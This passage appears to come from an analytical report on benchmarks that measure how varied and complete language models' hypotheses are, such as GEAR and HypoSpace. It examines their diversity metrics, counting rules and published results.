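| GPT-4.1-mini | 23% | 1.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18% | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 1.18 | 0.27 |
| NextCoder-7B | 7% | 1.14 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5% | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | near 0% | 1.07 | 0.54 |

The biggest difference is in consistency. Only 35% of the hypotheses fit their observations. Of the rest, 4,346 were in the wrong format or didn't run, and 28,159 ran but got at least one observation wrong. The models could nearly always write a working function, apart from Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the format only 15% of the time. Most usually failed to write one that fit four or fewer observations.

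Consistency rates also varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. o1's rate was 97% on ACRE and 95% on List Functions, but 60% on Mini-ARC and 35% on ARC-2025. Llama-3.3-70B's rate was 59% on ACRE and 3% on ARC-2025.

The stopping rule makes it possible to estimate how many of the consistent hypotheses were new. Nine models and 1,500 problems make 13,500 runs, if the same puzzle with a different number of observations counts as a separate problem. If each run ended at its third bad hypothesis, there were about 40,500 bad hypotheses. Only 32,505 were unusable or inconsistent, so roughly 8,000 must have fit the observations but mostly repeated earlier predictions. That leaves about 9,800 new hypotheses among the 17,835 consistent ones, or 0.7 per run. A typical run therefore produced one acceptable hypothesis or none. The long lists came mainly from o1 and o4-mini, which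 He and colleagues report produced about two to four more consistent hypotheses per problem than the other models.

As the number of observations rose from one to four, both γ and β fell, while the consistency rate changed relatively little. This fall in diversity is expected when the admissible set shrinks. However, GEAR can't show whether the models also found a smaller share of the admissible hypotheses. Chen and colleagues can measure that share because they have complete lists, and they found that it can fall as the set grows, even while validity stays high.

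Among the open-weight models, He and colleagues found only a weak link between size and diversity, and they suggest that training data and methods may matter more. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, had a lower β than Qwen2.5-7B, which has a tenth of the parameters. Larger models did have higher consistency rates. The two with at least 70 billion parameters had rates of 25% and 18%, and none of the four small ones exceeded 10%.

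These numbers are probably too low for current models, especially the consistency rates. Salimi and colleagues tested 2026 models such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash in AbductionBench, but they scored them mainly against reference answers and didn't compute GEAR's scores for sets of hypotheses. We therefore don't know γ and β for current models. The problems with how GEAR averages γ and β don't depend on the models' age.

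### A longer list has a higher γ

γ can be higher simply because a model produced more hypotheses. Suppose that all of a model's functions agree on two thirds of the probes and that no two of them agree on the remaining third. With *k* functions, each probe in the first group has one prediction and each probe in the second has *k*, so

γ = 2/3 + *k*/3.

| Number of hypotheses | γ | β |
|---|---|---|
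| 2 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.5 |

γ triples, but β stays at 0.5 because every pair of functions in the set differs by the same amount, however long the list is.

He and colleagues work out which combinations of γ and β are possible for a given *k*, which gives some idea of how much the length matters in their results. On List Functions, o4-mini had a γ of 3.42 and a β of 0.49. By their formula, a single problem with both values would need at least nine hypotheses. GPT-4.1-mini had a γ of 1.45 and a β of 0.30 on the same benchmark.

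We can compare the two models on roughly equal terms by estimating γ for a typical pair of hypotheses from each. For two functions that return an output on every probe, γ = 2/(2 − β), which gives about 1.32 for o4-mini and 1.18 for GPT-4.1-mini. o4-mini still scores higher, but most of the original gap between 3.42 and 1.45 disappears. The calculation is crude because it starts from averages over different problems, but it suggests that the gap was mostly due to how many hypotheses each model had.

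This isn't necessarily a fault, because counting hypotheses is supposed to reward a model for finding more of them. γ rises only when a new hypothesis predicts something that the earlier ones didn't, and GEAR's stopping rule allows a long list only if the model keeps producing acceptable hypotheses. But β is the better guide to how much a model's hypotheses differ from each other, so o4-mini's γ of 3.42 shouldn't be read as evidence that its hypotheses are more varied than another model's. γ would also be misleading for comparing studies that gave their models different numbers of attempts.

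Ecologists have the same difficulty when one survey collects more specimens than another, and they handle it with rarefaction, which compares random samples of equal size. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, applied this to the opinions that seven language models gave on 100 open-ended questions. Models with no assigned persona gave an average of 338 opinions per question, and models that played characters with detailed biographies gave 204. Yao randomly cut the sets being compared to equal size 30 times and averaged the results. At equal size, the models with biographies expressed between 13% and 61% more kinds of opinion than the models with no persona. Yao didn't do this for the average distance between pairs of opinions, because that doesn't grow with the size of the set.

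GEAR's β is the average distance within one set, which Yao calls a measure of α-diversity. Yao keeps β for comparisons between sets.

GEAR's hypotheses would allow the same treatment. A tester could draw three consistent hypotheses at random from each model's list, calculate γ, and repeat. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) reports diversity for random subsets of every size from 1 to 150, which gives a curve for each pool of ideas. GEAR's lists are too short for much of a curve. They also come from chained sampling, in which later hypotheses are meant to differ from earlier ones, so a random three from a list of nine may differ more than the first three would. Even β could therefore depend somewhat on the length of the list. Comparing the first three hypotheses from each model would avoid this, but only for problems on which both models found at least three.

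### Averages that leave out the failures

Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average β in the table, 0.54, even though it almost never produced a consistent hypothesis. GEAR measures diversity only among consistent hypotheses. If a model produces fewer than two for a problem, there is no pair to compare, so the average excludes that problem.

The published figures show that few problems are left. Llama-3.1-8B has a β for only one of the four benchmarks, ACRE, so its "average" is just the ACRE value. Its consistency rate there was 0.48%. A run stops at the third bad hypothesis, so a run with two consistent hypotheses has at most five in total and a consistency rate of at least 40%. With an average of 0.48%, at most 1.2% of the ACRE problems can have had two. He and colleagues used 100 puzzles per benchmark with up to four different numbers of observations, so there were at most 400 ACRE problems.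 The highest diversity score in the study therefore comes from at most four problems.

Other results have the same weakness in a milder form. The highest β on any single benchmark is 0.58, for Qwen2.5-72B on Mini-ARC, where only 3% of its hypotheses were consistent. This β has the same weight in the model's overall average as its ACRE result, which is based on far more hypotheses.

This also affects the finding about size. He and colleagues write that Llama-3.3-70B trails Gemma-2-9B on β. That is true in their chart, which averages over problems, but in their table, which averages over benchmarks, Llama is slightly ahead (0.22 to 0.19). Gemma solved few problems outside ACRE, so its average over problems mostly reflects ACRE, where its β was 0.41 and Llama's was 0.20. The average over benchmarks gives equal weight to Mini-ARC, where Gemma's β was 0. Neither average compares the two models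 on the same problems. The link between size and diversity may be weak, but these averages can't establish that.

He and colleagues notice the effect when they discuss coverage. On ARC-2025, o1's consistent hypotheses returned an output on only 87% of probes, while those from NextCoder-7B, which had a consistency rate of 0.06%, did so on 100%. He and colleagues explain that o1 and o4-mini solved harder problems, on which programs more often run forever or run out of memory. The same reasoning applies to β, but they don't extend it to their comparison of large and small models.

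Leaving out invalid outputs can reverse a comparison of how diverse two models are. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) had models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. Each task described the input but left open what the program should do with it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. Shypula and colleagues compared models trained only to imitate example answers with models further trained on which answers people prefer. The models with preference training produced more duplicates among their valid programs, but they were more diverse when every attempt counted, because many more of their programs were valid.

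Their simplest score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts, so an invalid program counts as an attempt but adds nothing to the number of valid programs. This works well when every model gets the same number of attempts, which isn't the case in GEAR. They also use a score based on pairs, in which two invalid programs count as identical and a valid program always counts as different from an invalid one. The second rule is odd because a model that wrote 16 invalid programs and 16 valid ones that all did the same thing would score 0.52 out of 1 without producing any variety.

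GEAR could more simply set β to zero for every problem with fewer than two consistent hypotheses. Llama-3.1-8B's score on ACRE would then drop from 0.54 to less than 0.01. The new score would mix two abilities, fitting the evidence and finding different ways to fit it, so readers would still want to see the consistency rate and the original β. The best way to tell whether one model's hypotheses are more varied than another's is probably to compare lists of equal length on problems that both models solved, though there would be hardly any such problems for the weakest models in GEAR.

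### Hypotheses that aren't programs

GEAR can count hypotheses without an answer key because each one is a function it can run. But most explanations people care about aren't functions. When a doctor suspects an infection, or an engineer suspects a faulty cable, no program returns the prediction for each new input.

He and colleagues argue that the framework could still apply. They say it needs a set of probes, a way to get each hypothesis's prediction for each probe, a test of whether two predictions are the same, and a measure of how much a set of predictions covers. When the hypotheses are programs, a computer can run them and check whether their predictions are equal. When they are sentences, a language model would have to do both jobs, and its answers could change from one run to the next. They suggest sampling repeatedly and translating the sentences into a form that a computer can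 execute, and they expect GEAR to become more usable for ordinary language as such tools improve. They haven't tested any of this, and relying on a language model would give up the method's main advantage, which is that nobody has to judge the hypotheses.

AbductionBench is an example of evaluation without execution. It covers medicine, cybersecurity and other fields in which many of the answers are free text. Salimi and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each free-text explanation matched the reference one. The same judge model also counted the distinct hypotheses in each tested model's written reasoning. This method works for any subject, but it counts every candidate mentioned, whether or not it fits the evidence, and it relies on the judge model to determine whether two hypotheses are different.

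## How is the count taken when every valid hypothesis is known?

GEAR can show how much a model's hypotheses differ, but not how many the model missed. Counting the missed ones requires knowing every admissible hypothesis. In HypoSpace, Chen and colleagues use only problems small enough for a program to list them all. They then check which of these hypotheses a model finds.

### Three rates

The list must be sound, meaning that every hypothesis on it fits the observations, and complete, meaning that it leaves out none that fit. Let |*H*| be the length of the list and *N* the number of hypotheses the model proposes. Chen and colleagues calculate three rates:

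validity = (proposals that fit the observations) / *N*

uniqueness = (proposals that differ from all earlier ones) / *N*

recovery = (proposals that fit and also differ from all earlier ones) / |*H*|

*N* is usually set equal to |*H*|, so a model has just enough attempts to find every valid hypothesis if it makes no mistakes and never repeats itself.

For example, in the earlier problem with the inputs 1 to 4, each model is told that 1 gives yes and 2 gives no. This leaves four admissible functions, so each model gets four attempts.

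| Attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Odd | Odd |
| 2 | Odd | Perfect square |
| 3 | Odd | Even (doesn't fit) |
| 4 | Odd | Greater than 2 (doesn't fit) |
| Validity | 100% | 50% |
| Uniqueness | 25% | 100% |
| Recovery | 25% | 50% |

Model A never makes a mistake, and if the author meant "odd" it would also get full marks on a held-out test, but it found only one of the four functions. Uniqueness means little by itself, because a model could reach 100% with only wrong proposals. Two of Model B's four different proposals were wrong.

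Chen and colleagues describe the proposals as independent samples, but in their formulas the model receives its own earlier proposals each time it writes a new one, which is chained sampling in this report's terms.

### Diagrams, blocks and inherited traits

In the first task, someone disturbs one variable at a time and records which others change. A hypothesis is a diagram without loops, with arrows from causes to effects. A diagram is valid if the variables downstream of each disturbed variable are exactly the ones that changed in response. Two diagrams count as different if they have different arrows.

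Suppose there are three variables, and disturbing A changes both B and C. Five diagrams fit. A might cause B and C separately. A might cause B, which causes C, with or without a direct arrow from A to C. Or A might cause C, which causes B, with or without a direct arrow from A to B. If disturbing B changes C, only two diagrams remain, A → B → C and the same diagram with an added arrow from A to C. Disturbing C doesn't help, because it changes nothing else in either diagram. A scientist could tell them apart by holding B fixed while disturbing A, but the task doesn't include experiments of that kind.

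In the second task, the model sees a grid from above. The view shows which cells contain at least one block, but not how high each stack is. The model proposes a three-dimensional structure, which is valid if it produces the same view and no block floats. On the standard 3×3 grid, a stack can be one, two or three blocks high, so three occupied cells allow 3³ = 27 structures.

The third task is a simplified version of genetics. Each parent either has a trait or lacks it, and the model sees whether the offspring has it for some combinations of parents. The model proposes a logical rule, such as "the mother has it and the father doesn't", and the rule is valid if it matches every offspring shown. Harder levels allow more logical operators and longer rules. Swapping the two sides of an "and" doesn't make a new rule, but many rules with identical outputs count separately.

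### Valid but repeated

Chen and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. On the smaller versions of the first two tasks, with six variables and 27 block structures respectively, the best models, GPT-5 and Grok-4, recovered about 99% or more of the valid hypotheses. Claude Opus 4 recovered about half on both tasks, and GPT-4o recovered 7% of the diagrams and 14% of the block structures.

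The three strongest models then got longer lists, one with 160 diagrams and one with 125 block structures.

| Model | Validity on both | Recovery, 160 diagrams | Recovery, 125 block structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 72% | 65% |
| Grok-4 | 100% | 58% | 79% |

Since every proposal was valid, each missing hypothesis corresponds to a repeat of one the model had already given. About 46 of GPT-5's 160 diagrams were repeats. Chen and colleagues call this mode collapse, a model's tendency to return to a few answers, but that seems too strong for a model that produced 114 different diagrams. Picking 160 times at random from the full list, with repeats allowed, would find about 63% of it. The three models did somewhat better or slightly worse than this, even though they had access to their earlier proposals, so they may mostly have failed to keep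 track of a long list.

The models differ more clearly on the hard version of the genetics task. The number of attempts equals the length of the list, and each attempt produces a new valid rule, a repeated valid rule or an invalid one. The table shows the share of each, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Valid and new (recovery) | Valid but repeated | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
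| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 5% | 48% |
| Grok-4 | 37% | 4% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36% | 5% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 13% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 54% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11% | 56% | 33% |

GPT-4o has slightly higher validity than GPT-5 (68% against 65%) but recovers far fewer of the rules (14% against 48%). The difference in validity is probably noise, because GPT-4o's validity had a standard deviation of 37 points across problems. If each setting used 30 sets of observations, as in the instructions for Chen and colleagues' code, the standard error of GPT-4o's average alone would be about 7 points. The difference in recovery is about ten times its standard error.

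The two models with the lowest recovery have the highest validity. Both could keep their validity high by repeating a safe rule, while a model that tries a new rule each time will make more mistakes once it has used the obvious ones. Validity here therefore partly measures caution. Ranked by validity alone, GPT-4o would come first of the seven models and Claude Opus 4 last.

The table also shows that low recovery has more than one cause. Grok-4 hardly ever repeats a valid rule, so it would gain most from better checking against the observations, while GPT-4o would gain most from repeating itself less. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their results on this task and recommend reporting the three rates together.

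### A preference for simple hypotheses

Chen and colleagues also looked at which hypotheses the models missed. They called a diagram simple if it had at most three arrows, a rule simple if it had at most three operators, and a block structure simple if at least half its blocks were on the ground.

With six variables, 93% of the valid diagrams GPT-4o produced were simple, compared with 47% for GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini. Since those three found nearly every valid diagram, about 47% of all valid diagrams must be simple. The models in between found a larger share of the simple diagrams than of the complex ones. Claude Opus 4 found 71% and 36% respectively, and DeepSeek-R1 found 96% and 66%.

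On the hard genetics task, at least 96% of each model's valid rules were simple, and no model recovered any rule with four or five operators. The second result is a little odd, because 4% of Grok-4's valid rules had four or five operators. Perhaps the check for duplicates reduced them to shorter rules that Grok-4 had already found.

This preference may not be a fault. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 different functions, so a long rule often gives the same outputs as a short one, and a person would have little reason to write down the long one. Harman counted simplicity among the things that make an explanation better, and a scientist with time to test only five rules would probably want to start with the short ones. The preference does more harm in the causal task, where the real system may well have more than three arrows and a model like GPT-4o would seldom propose such a system.

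To counter the preference, Chen and colleagues asked for each level of complexity separately, starting with rules with no operators, then rules with exactly one, and so on. They divided the attempts among the levels in proportion to the number of admissible rules at each. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 78 rules (49 simple and 29 complex), so the results can be given as counts.

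| Model | Rules found, ordinary prompting | Rules found, level by level | Complex rules among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 24 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 22 | 0 |
| Grok-4 | 26 | 29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Four of the seven models found more rules this way and three found fewer. Only Grok-4 found more than one complex rule. All of GPT-4o's gain and most of Claude Opus 4's came from simple rules, so the method seems to have helped these two models mainly by organising their search. GPT-5 and Gemini each found seven fewer simple rules, because more than a third of their attempts were at complex levels where they found almost nothing.

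These differences are also small compared with the variation between experiments. With ordinary prompting, GPT-4o recovered 5% of the rules here but 14% in the main results for the hard task. Its gain from the new method was nine points, the same size as that gap. The method requires knowing the number of admissible rules at each level, and a user who knew that would have little need for the model's list.

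### Six yeast genes

Chen and colleagues tried the approach on one set of laboratory data, published in 2016. It covers six yeast genes that help move material around the cell. Researchers had removed each gene separately, as well as seven of the possible pairs, and measured how well the yeast grew. Chen and colleagues reduced each measurement to "viable" or "lethal", hid the names of the genes, and listed every Boolean rule that fitted all 13 results.

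They also tracked how the list shrank as they added the results for gene pairs. The result for one pair shortened it much more than the others did. Yeast survived losing either gene in that pair but died when it lost both, which geneticists call synthetic lethality. Platt wanted scientists to look for results like this, which exclude many hypotheses at once.

GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered every rule, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 86%. None of the four proposed an invalid rule. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B proposed various rules, but none fitted. The published scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the list had seven rules and that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini each missed one.

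The yeast case shows that someone can build a complete list from real measurements, at least for six genes. A single problem with about seven answers is too small to compare the models that did well on it. Turning growth rates into "viable" and "lethal" also removes measurement error and intermediate cases, which are much of what makes real genetic data hard to explain.

### The denominator depends on the language

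With a complete list, a tester can say that a model found 114 of 160 hypotheses without having to judge whether a hypothesis is plausible or whether the probes were well chosen. The tester can also see what kind of hypothesis is missing, as in the results on complexity.

The figure of 160 is exact only for the chosen language, though. Suppose a view from above shows three occupied cells. If stacks can be up to three blocks high, 27 structures fit the view. If they can be up to five high, 125 do. If the limit is three but blocks may float, each occupied cell can have any non-empty combination of the three layers, which makes seven possibilities per cell and 7³ = 343 structures. A model that gave the original 27 would have a recovery of 100%, 22% or 8%, depending on the tester's rules.

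This does no harm in the block task, because the prompt states the rules, but in science people often disagree about the language itself. A list of every diagram over six measured variables omits the possibility that a seventh, unmeasured variable causes two of them, so a model would get no credit for suggesting it.

### Listing and inventing

A more serious objection is that a model could score well by listing possibilities mechanically. Each of the 27 block structures can be written as a three-digit number giving the heights of the three stacks, from 111, 112, 113 and 121 up to 333. Anyone who notices this can finish the task by counting, without thinking about blocks again. A short program could do it with three nested loops, and another could go through every possible set of arrows and keep the loop-free diagrams that fit the observations. Chen and colleagues must already have such programs,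 since they need them to make the lists.

High recovery may therefore reflect orderly listing more than the invention of explanations. This would explain why models that reason at length before answering, and so have room to work through the cases in order, do far better than the others. It would also explain why they are nearly perfect on 27 structures but start repeating themselves on 125, since it is easy to lose track of a long list. But when Lavoisier proposed that burning things combine with oxygen, he had no list of candidate substances to work through, and the hard part was coming up with the candidate.

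There is some direct evidence that models search in an order. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open-weight models logic puzzles whose solutions were all known. In the main set, each of five entities takes a different one of five values, and the clues leave two, four or six possible assignments. The models received each puzzle 32 times and were told that any solution would do. They kept returning to one solution per puzzle. Any two models shared their most frequent solution on 63% to 91% of the puzzles, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

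Hou and Tang could often predict the favourite by using a solver that first fills in the entity with the fewest remaining options, tries the values in the order the puzzle states them, backs up when it gets stuck, and reports the first complete solution. On new puzzles where a solver that took the entities in name order would have reached a different solution, the three main models gave the first solver's answer on 42% to 48% of requests and the second's on 11% to 16%. Reversing the order of the values shifted the models' answers towards the newly predicted solution by more than 40 percentage points. Since this change only reorders a list of labels, the models' preference can't be a judgement about which solution is better.

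To test whether the models could reach the other solutions, Hou and Tang added clues that left only one. The main models found the remaining solution at least 95% of the time on average, including solutions they had otherwise given on only 4% to 10% of requests. The added clues make the puzzle easier, so this isn't quite a fair test of whether the models can reach those solutions unaided. Still, it suggests that a model that keeps giving the same answer can often give another. Models with low recovery in HypoSpace may sometimes also be able to generate the hypotheses they miss.

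The ordered search explains only part of the models' behavior. When Hou and Tang asked for a different solution, the new answer continued the predicted search in only three of the eight cases they examined. A model strictly working through a list would have moved to the next item each time. So these models probably start with something like an ordered search, then do something less regular when asked for another solution.

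### Newer models and one answer at a time

The closest results for 2026 models come from ModeBench, a set of five tasks in which a program checks each answer and identifies which of the possible solutions it is. The tasks include colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, reaching a target number by arithmetic, and choosing ingredients that meet dietary limits. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on these tasks, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

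On four of the tasks, the models solved between 97% and 100% of the problems but averaged only 1.4 to 2.3 different solutions in eight attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 of its answers right on the hardest graph-colouring problems in the comparison. Two of its right answers to the same problem were identical 95% of the time, compared with about 19% if it had chosen evenly among the known solutions. Even with 512 attempts per problem, it averaged fewer than three different colourings at every difficulty level, while the easiest level has about six known colourings per problem.

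This is much narrower than HypoSpace would suggest, but the models had a different task. Each attempt was a fresh conversation, and the prompt asked for exactly one answer. A model that gives the same correct colouring 512 times has done what the prompt asked, and the experiment doesn't show how many colourings it could have listed. Better models now solve problems like these extremely reliably without varying their answers, but their recovery on HypoSpace could be anywhere from modest to perfect.

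One reason for the narrowness may be training. Laboratories often train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where every correct answer earns the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can still favour one answer. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The average reward is 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 over the average. In their analysis, training reinforces each answer by its advantage multiplied by its current probability, which is 0.2 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The gap in probability between the two therefore widens, even though both answers are equally good.

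Sinha and colleagues propose dividing the reward by how often the answer occurs, which removes the advantage of common answers. They used HypoSpace as one of their tests and report that the change made the model concentrate less on a few answers. In experiments by d'Aliberti and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning made a small model's correct answers less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons, which fits the general account.

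### What Chen and colleagues claim

Chen and colleagues describe HypoSpace as a diagnostic tool, not a leaderboard, and write that it "does not claim to evaluate real-world scientific discovery". They chose artificial problems because these allow exact measurement. The 2025 version had "Evaluating LLM Creativity" in its title, which they changed to "A Diagnostic Benchmark" in the version published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

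The later title describes HypoSpace better. The benchmark measures whether a model can keep proposing valid alternatives without repeating itself, which a scientist's assistant needs to do. A model that fails with 27 block structures is unlikely to be thorough with a harder problem, but success doesn't show whether a model can think of an explanation that nobody has listed.

A partial list is a possible compromise. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) describes Open-HypBench, a benchmark in which the designers plant known mechanisms in the data and a model has to explore the data and propose hypotheses. An intervention then tests each distinct proposal. Every supported proposal counts towards precision (the share of proposals that are supported), and those that match a planted mechanism also count towards recall (the share of planted mechanisms found). A model can therefore get credit for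 an explanation the designers didn't think of, which is impossible if the list is supposed to be complete. However, recall covers only what the designers planted, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, has to decide whether a proposal matches a planted mechanism.

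## When do two hypotheses count as one?

Every count of hypotheses depends on a distinctness rule, a test for whether two hypotheses count as one or two. A tester can compare their wording, their structure after some simplification, or their predictions on a set of inputs. A tester can also ask a person or a language model to judge. These methods can give very different counts for the same answers.

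### One small set, counted four ways

Suppose that in HypoSpace's genetics task, both parents and their child have the trait. A model offers four rules for when a child has the trait, and all four fit this observation.

| Rule | Both parents have it | Only the mother | Only the father | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mother and father | yes | no | no | no |
| B. Father and mother | yes | no | no | no |
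| C. Mother | yes | yes | no | no |
| D. Mother and (mother or father) | yes | yes | no | no |

The number of hypotheses is anywhere from one to four, depending on the distinctness rule.

| What the tester compares | Rules that merge | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | none | 4 |
| Structure, after HypoSpace's simplification | A with B | 3 |
| Predictions on all four cases | A with B, C with D | 2 |
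| Predictions on every case except "only the mother" | all four | 1 |
| A judge's opinion | depends on the judge | probably 2 or 3 |

Comparing wording is easiest, but a model could then add a fifth hypothesis to this set just by writing "both parents have it".

The structural count depends on how far the tester simplifies the hypotheses. Rule D adds nothing to rule C, because a mother with the trait already satisfies "mother or father". HypoSpace's check doesn't make that simplification, but if it did, the structural count would also be two. A tester can compare yes-or-no formulas on every case. This isn't possible with Python programs like those in GEAR, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same output. Testers have to simplify partially or compare outputs on a sample of inputs.

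A judge's count depends on what the judge thinks the hypotheses are for. If they are for predicting which children will have the trait, D adds nothing to C, so the judge counts two hypotheses. If they are for explaining how the trait works, the judge might see C and D as different mechanisms and count three.

### Forty formulas for eight functions

HypoSpace's genetics task uses the structural rule. Chen and colleagues count two formulas as one if they differ only in the order of their terms, in how identical operators are grouped, or in a repeated term, as in "mother and mother". Formulas that differ in any other way count separately.

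Chen and colleagues' most extreme example has a single observation. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, and one observation leaves the output undetermined for three of them, so at most 2^3 = 8 functions fit. Their list of valid hypotheses has 40 entries, so each function on it appears in at least five different forms on average.

They gave three models the problem and asked for step-by-step explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 of the 40 formulas, Grok-4 found 22 and GPT-4o found nine. Even among GPT-4o's nine formulas, at least two must express the same function.

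This changes what it means that no model recovered any rule with four or five operators, a result Chen and colleagues call a "catastrophic failure". Using only "and", "or" and "not", 14 of the 16 possible functions can be written with three operators or fewer. The exceptions are "exactly one parent has it" and "both or neither", which need four. These two are opposites, so any observation rules out one of them, and at most one of the eight functions in the example needs four operators. If the language has a separate operator for "exactly one", none of them does.

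A model that never writes more than three operators could therefore still find at least seven of the eight functions. The failure is mostly in writing long versions of functions that have short ones, which seems much less worrying than being unable to generate complex explanations.

The same problem affects Chen and colleagues' claim that all three models stopped too early. GPT-4o's stated reason for stopping was that it had covered the possibilities. That is false if there are 40 possibilities, but it might be true if we count functions, because nine formulas are enough to cover eight functions. The other two models stopped on the grounds that they had given enough or that the possibilities were unlimited. The possibilities are unlimited if formulas can be any length, since one can always add another redundant clause. Grouping each model's formulas by their outputs would show how many of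 the eight functions it found.

### The case for counting mechanisms

The best argument for counting two hypotheses separately is that their mechanisms can behave identically in one kind of experiment and differently in another. Suppose rule D describes a biological switch with a part that detects the trait in either parent, and rule C always makes the same predictions as D about parents and children. D predicts that if a biologist disabled that part, no child would have the trait, while C predicts no change. Counting C and D as one hypothesis would hide this testable difference.

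This reply works well for HypoSpace's causal diagrams. In the earlier example with three variables, five diagrams fit the observation that disturbing A changes both B and C. If someone then disturbs B and C separately, only three results are possible: B changes C, C changes B, or neither changes the other. A tester who compared predictions for these experiments would count three hypotheses, while Chen and colleagues compare the arrows and count five. I would count five here, because the arrows show whether A affects C directly or only through B, and so whether blocking B would stop A from affecting C.

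It is less convincing for the genetics formulas. The task doesn't connect the operators to any physical parts, so there is nothing to disable, and the four combinations of parents are all the possible data. In the yeast problem, by contrast, the data cover only 13 of the 64 combinations of six genes being present or removed. Two rules that fit all 13 might still predict different results for, say, removing three genes at once.

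The structural count also depends on notation. Decision trees and sets of if-then rules can both express any function of yes-or-no inputs, but a function may have many more forms in one notation than in the other. For the genetics task, reporting both the share of the 40 formulas and the share of the eight functions would be more informative.

### Why GEAR runs out of room

GEAR avoids this kind of double counting by comparing predictions. It says that distinct hypotheses should be separable, meaning that they give different outputs on at least one probe input. Its stopping rule is much stricter, with an 80% cutoff for repeated predictions. The repeats can come from different earlier hypotheses, which is a problem when there are only two possible outputs.

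ACRE has only the outputs "on" and "off". Suppose a model's first two hypotheses disagree on every probe input.

| Probe input | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Third hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | on |
| 2 | on | off | off |
| 3 | off | on | off |
| 4 | off | on | on |

The third hypothesis disagrees with each of the others on half the inputs and scores 2/3 against each of them on β-diversity, GEAR's measure of pairwise difference. But on every input, one of the first two hypotheses predicts "on" and the other "off", so GEAR rejects the third as a repeat, as it would any other third hypothesis.

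Complete disagreement is unlikely in practice, but the 80% cutoff creates a milder limit that always applies. To pass, a hypothesis must contradict all the earlier ones on more than 20% of the probe inputs. With two outputs, it can do this only where all the earlier ones agree. After the second hypothesis passes, they agree on less than 80% of the inputs. After the third, they agree on less than 60%, after the fourth on less than 40%, and after the fifth on less than 20%. A sixth hypothesis can't pass, however original it is. (This assumes that every program returns "on" or "off" on every input.)

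Since a run ends at the third bad hypothesis, a model can produce at most eight hypotheses for an ACRE problem, of which at most five count as new. The limit also rewards the wrong behavior, because a model can reach five by changing its predictions a little over 20% at a time, but may be unable to add a third new hypothesis if its first two are sharply opposed.

This probably affected the results of the strongest model. About 97% of o1's hypotheses on ACRE fitted the observations. With at most eight hypotheses in a run, an average of no more than about 0.24 per run were inconsistent, so nearly all of the three bad hypotheses that ended each run must have been repeats. Some may have repeated an earlier idea, while others may have been new ideas that the rule counted as repeats. He et al. also infer that runs become more likely to end because of repetition as the number of observations rises.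 The limit doesn't apply to List Functions or the grid puzzles, which have far more possible outputs.

GEAR also merges rules that differ only on inputs it doesn't probe. For example, "sort the numbers from smallest to largest" and "sort the numbers by their distance from zero" give different results for −5 and 3. But the List Functions probes contain only whole numbers from 0 to 99, so the two rules give the same result on every probe. He and colleagues mention the option of adding negative numbers or decimals, but they kept the benchmark's original range. Merging the two sorting rules is harmless if nobody will apply them to negative numbers. Otherwise, the tester loses a hypothesis that one well-chosen input would have distinguished from the other.

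### Sameness in ordinary language

When hypotheses are sentences, a judge has to decide whether each one fits the evidence and whether any two are the same. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) developed a way to group free-text answers. Their 1,100 prompts are requests with many good answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. They don't include requests for scientific hypotheses, but counting the answers also requires deciding which ones are the same.

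The researchers count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, a rule called functional equivalence. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them. They also tried standard measures of text similarity, but the results often did not match the human labels.

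The program counts a model's distinct answers by comparing each new answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. With ten independent attempts per prompt, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 groups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76 and the very small Llama-3.2-1B 6.74.

The small model's count of groups is high, but it includes bad answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a score in which a second model rates each answer, repeats earn nothing and later answers count for less. On this score, GPT-4o gets 3.27 out of 10 and Llama-3.2-1B gets 2.81. The quality rating serves roughly the same purpose as GEAR's consistency check, but it depends on how another model rates the answers.

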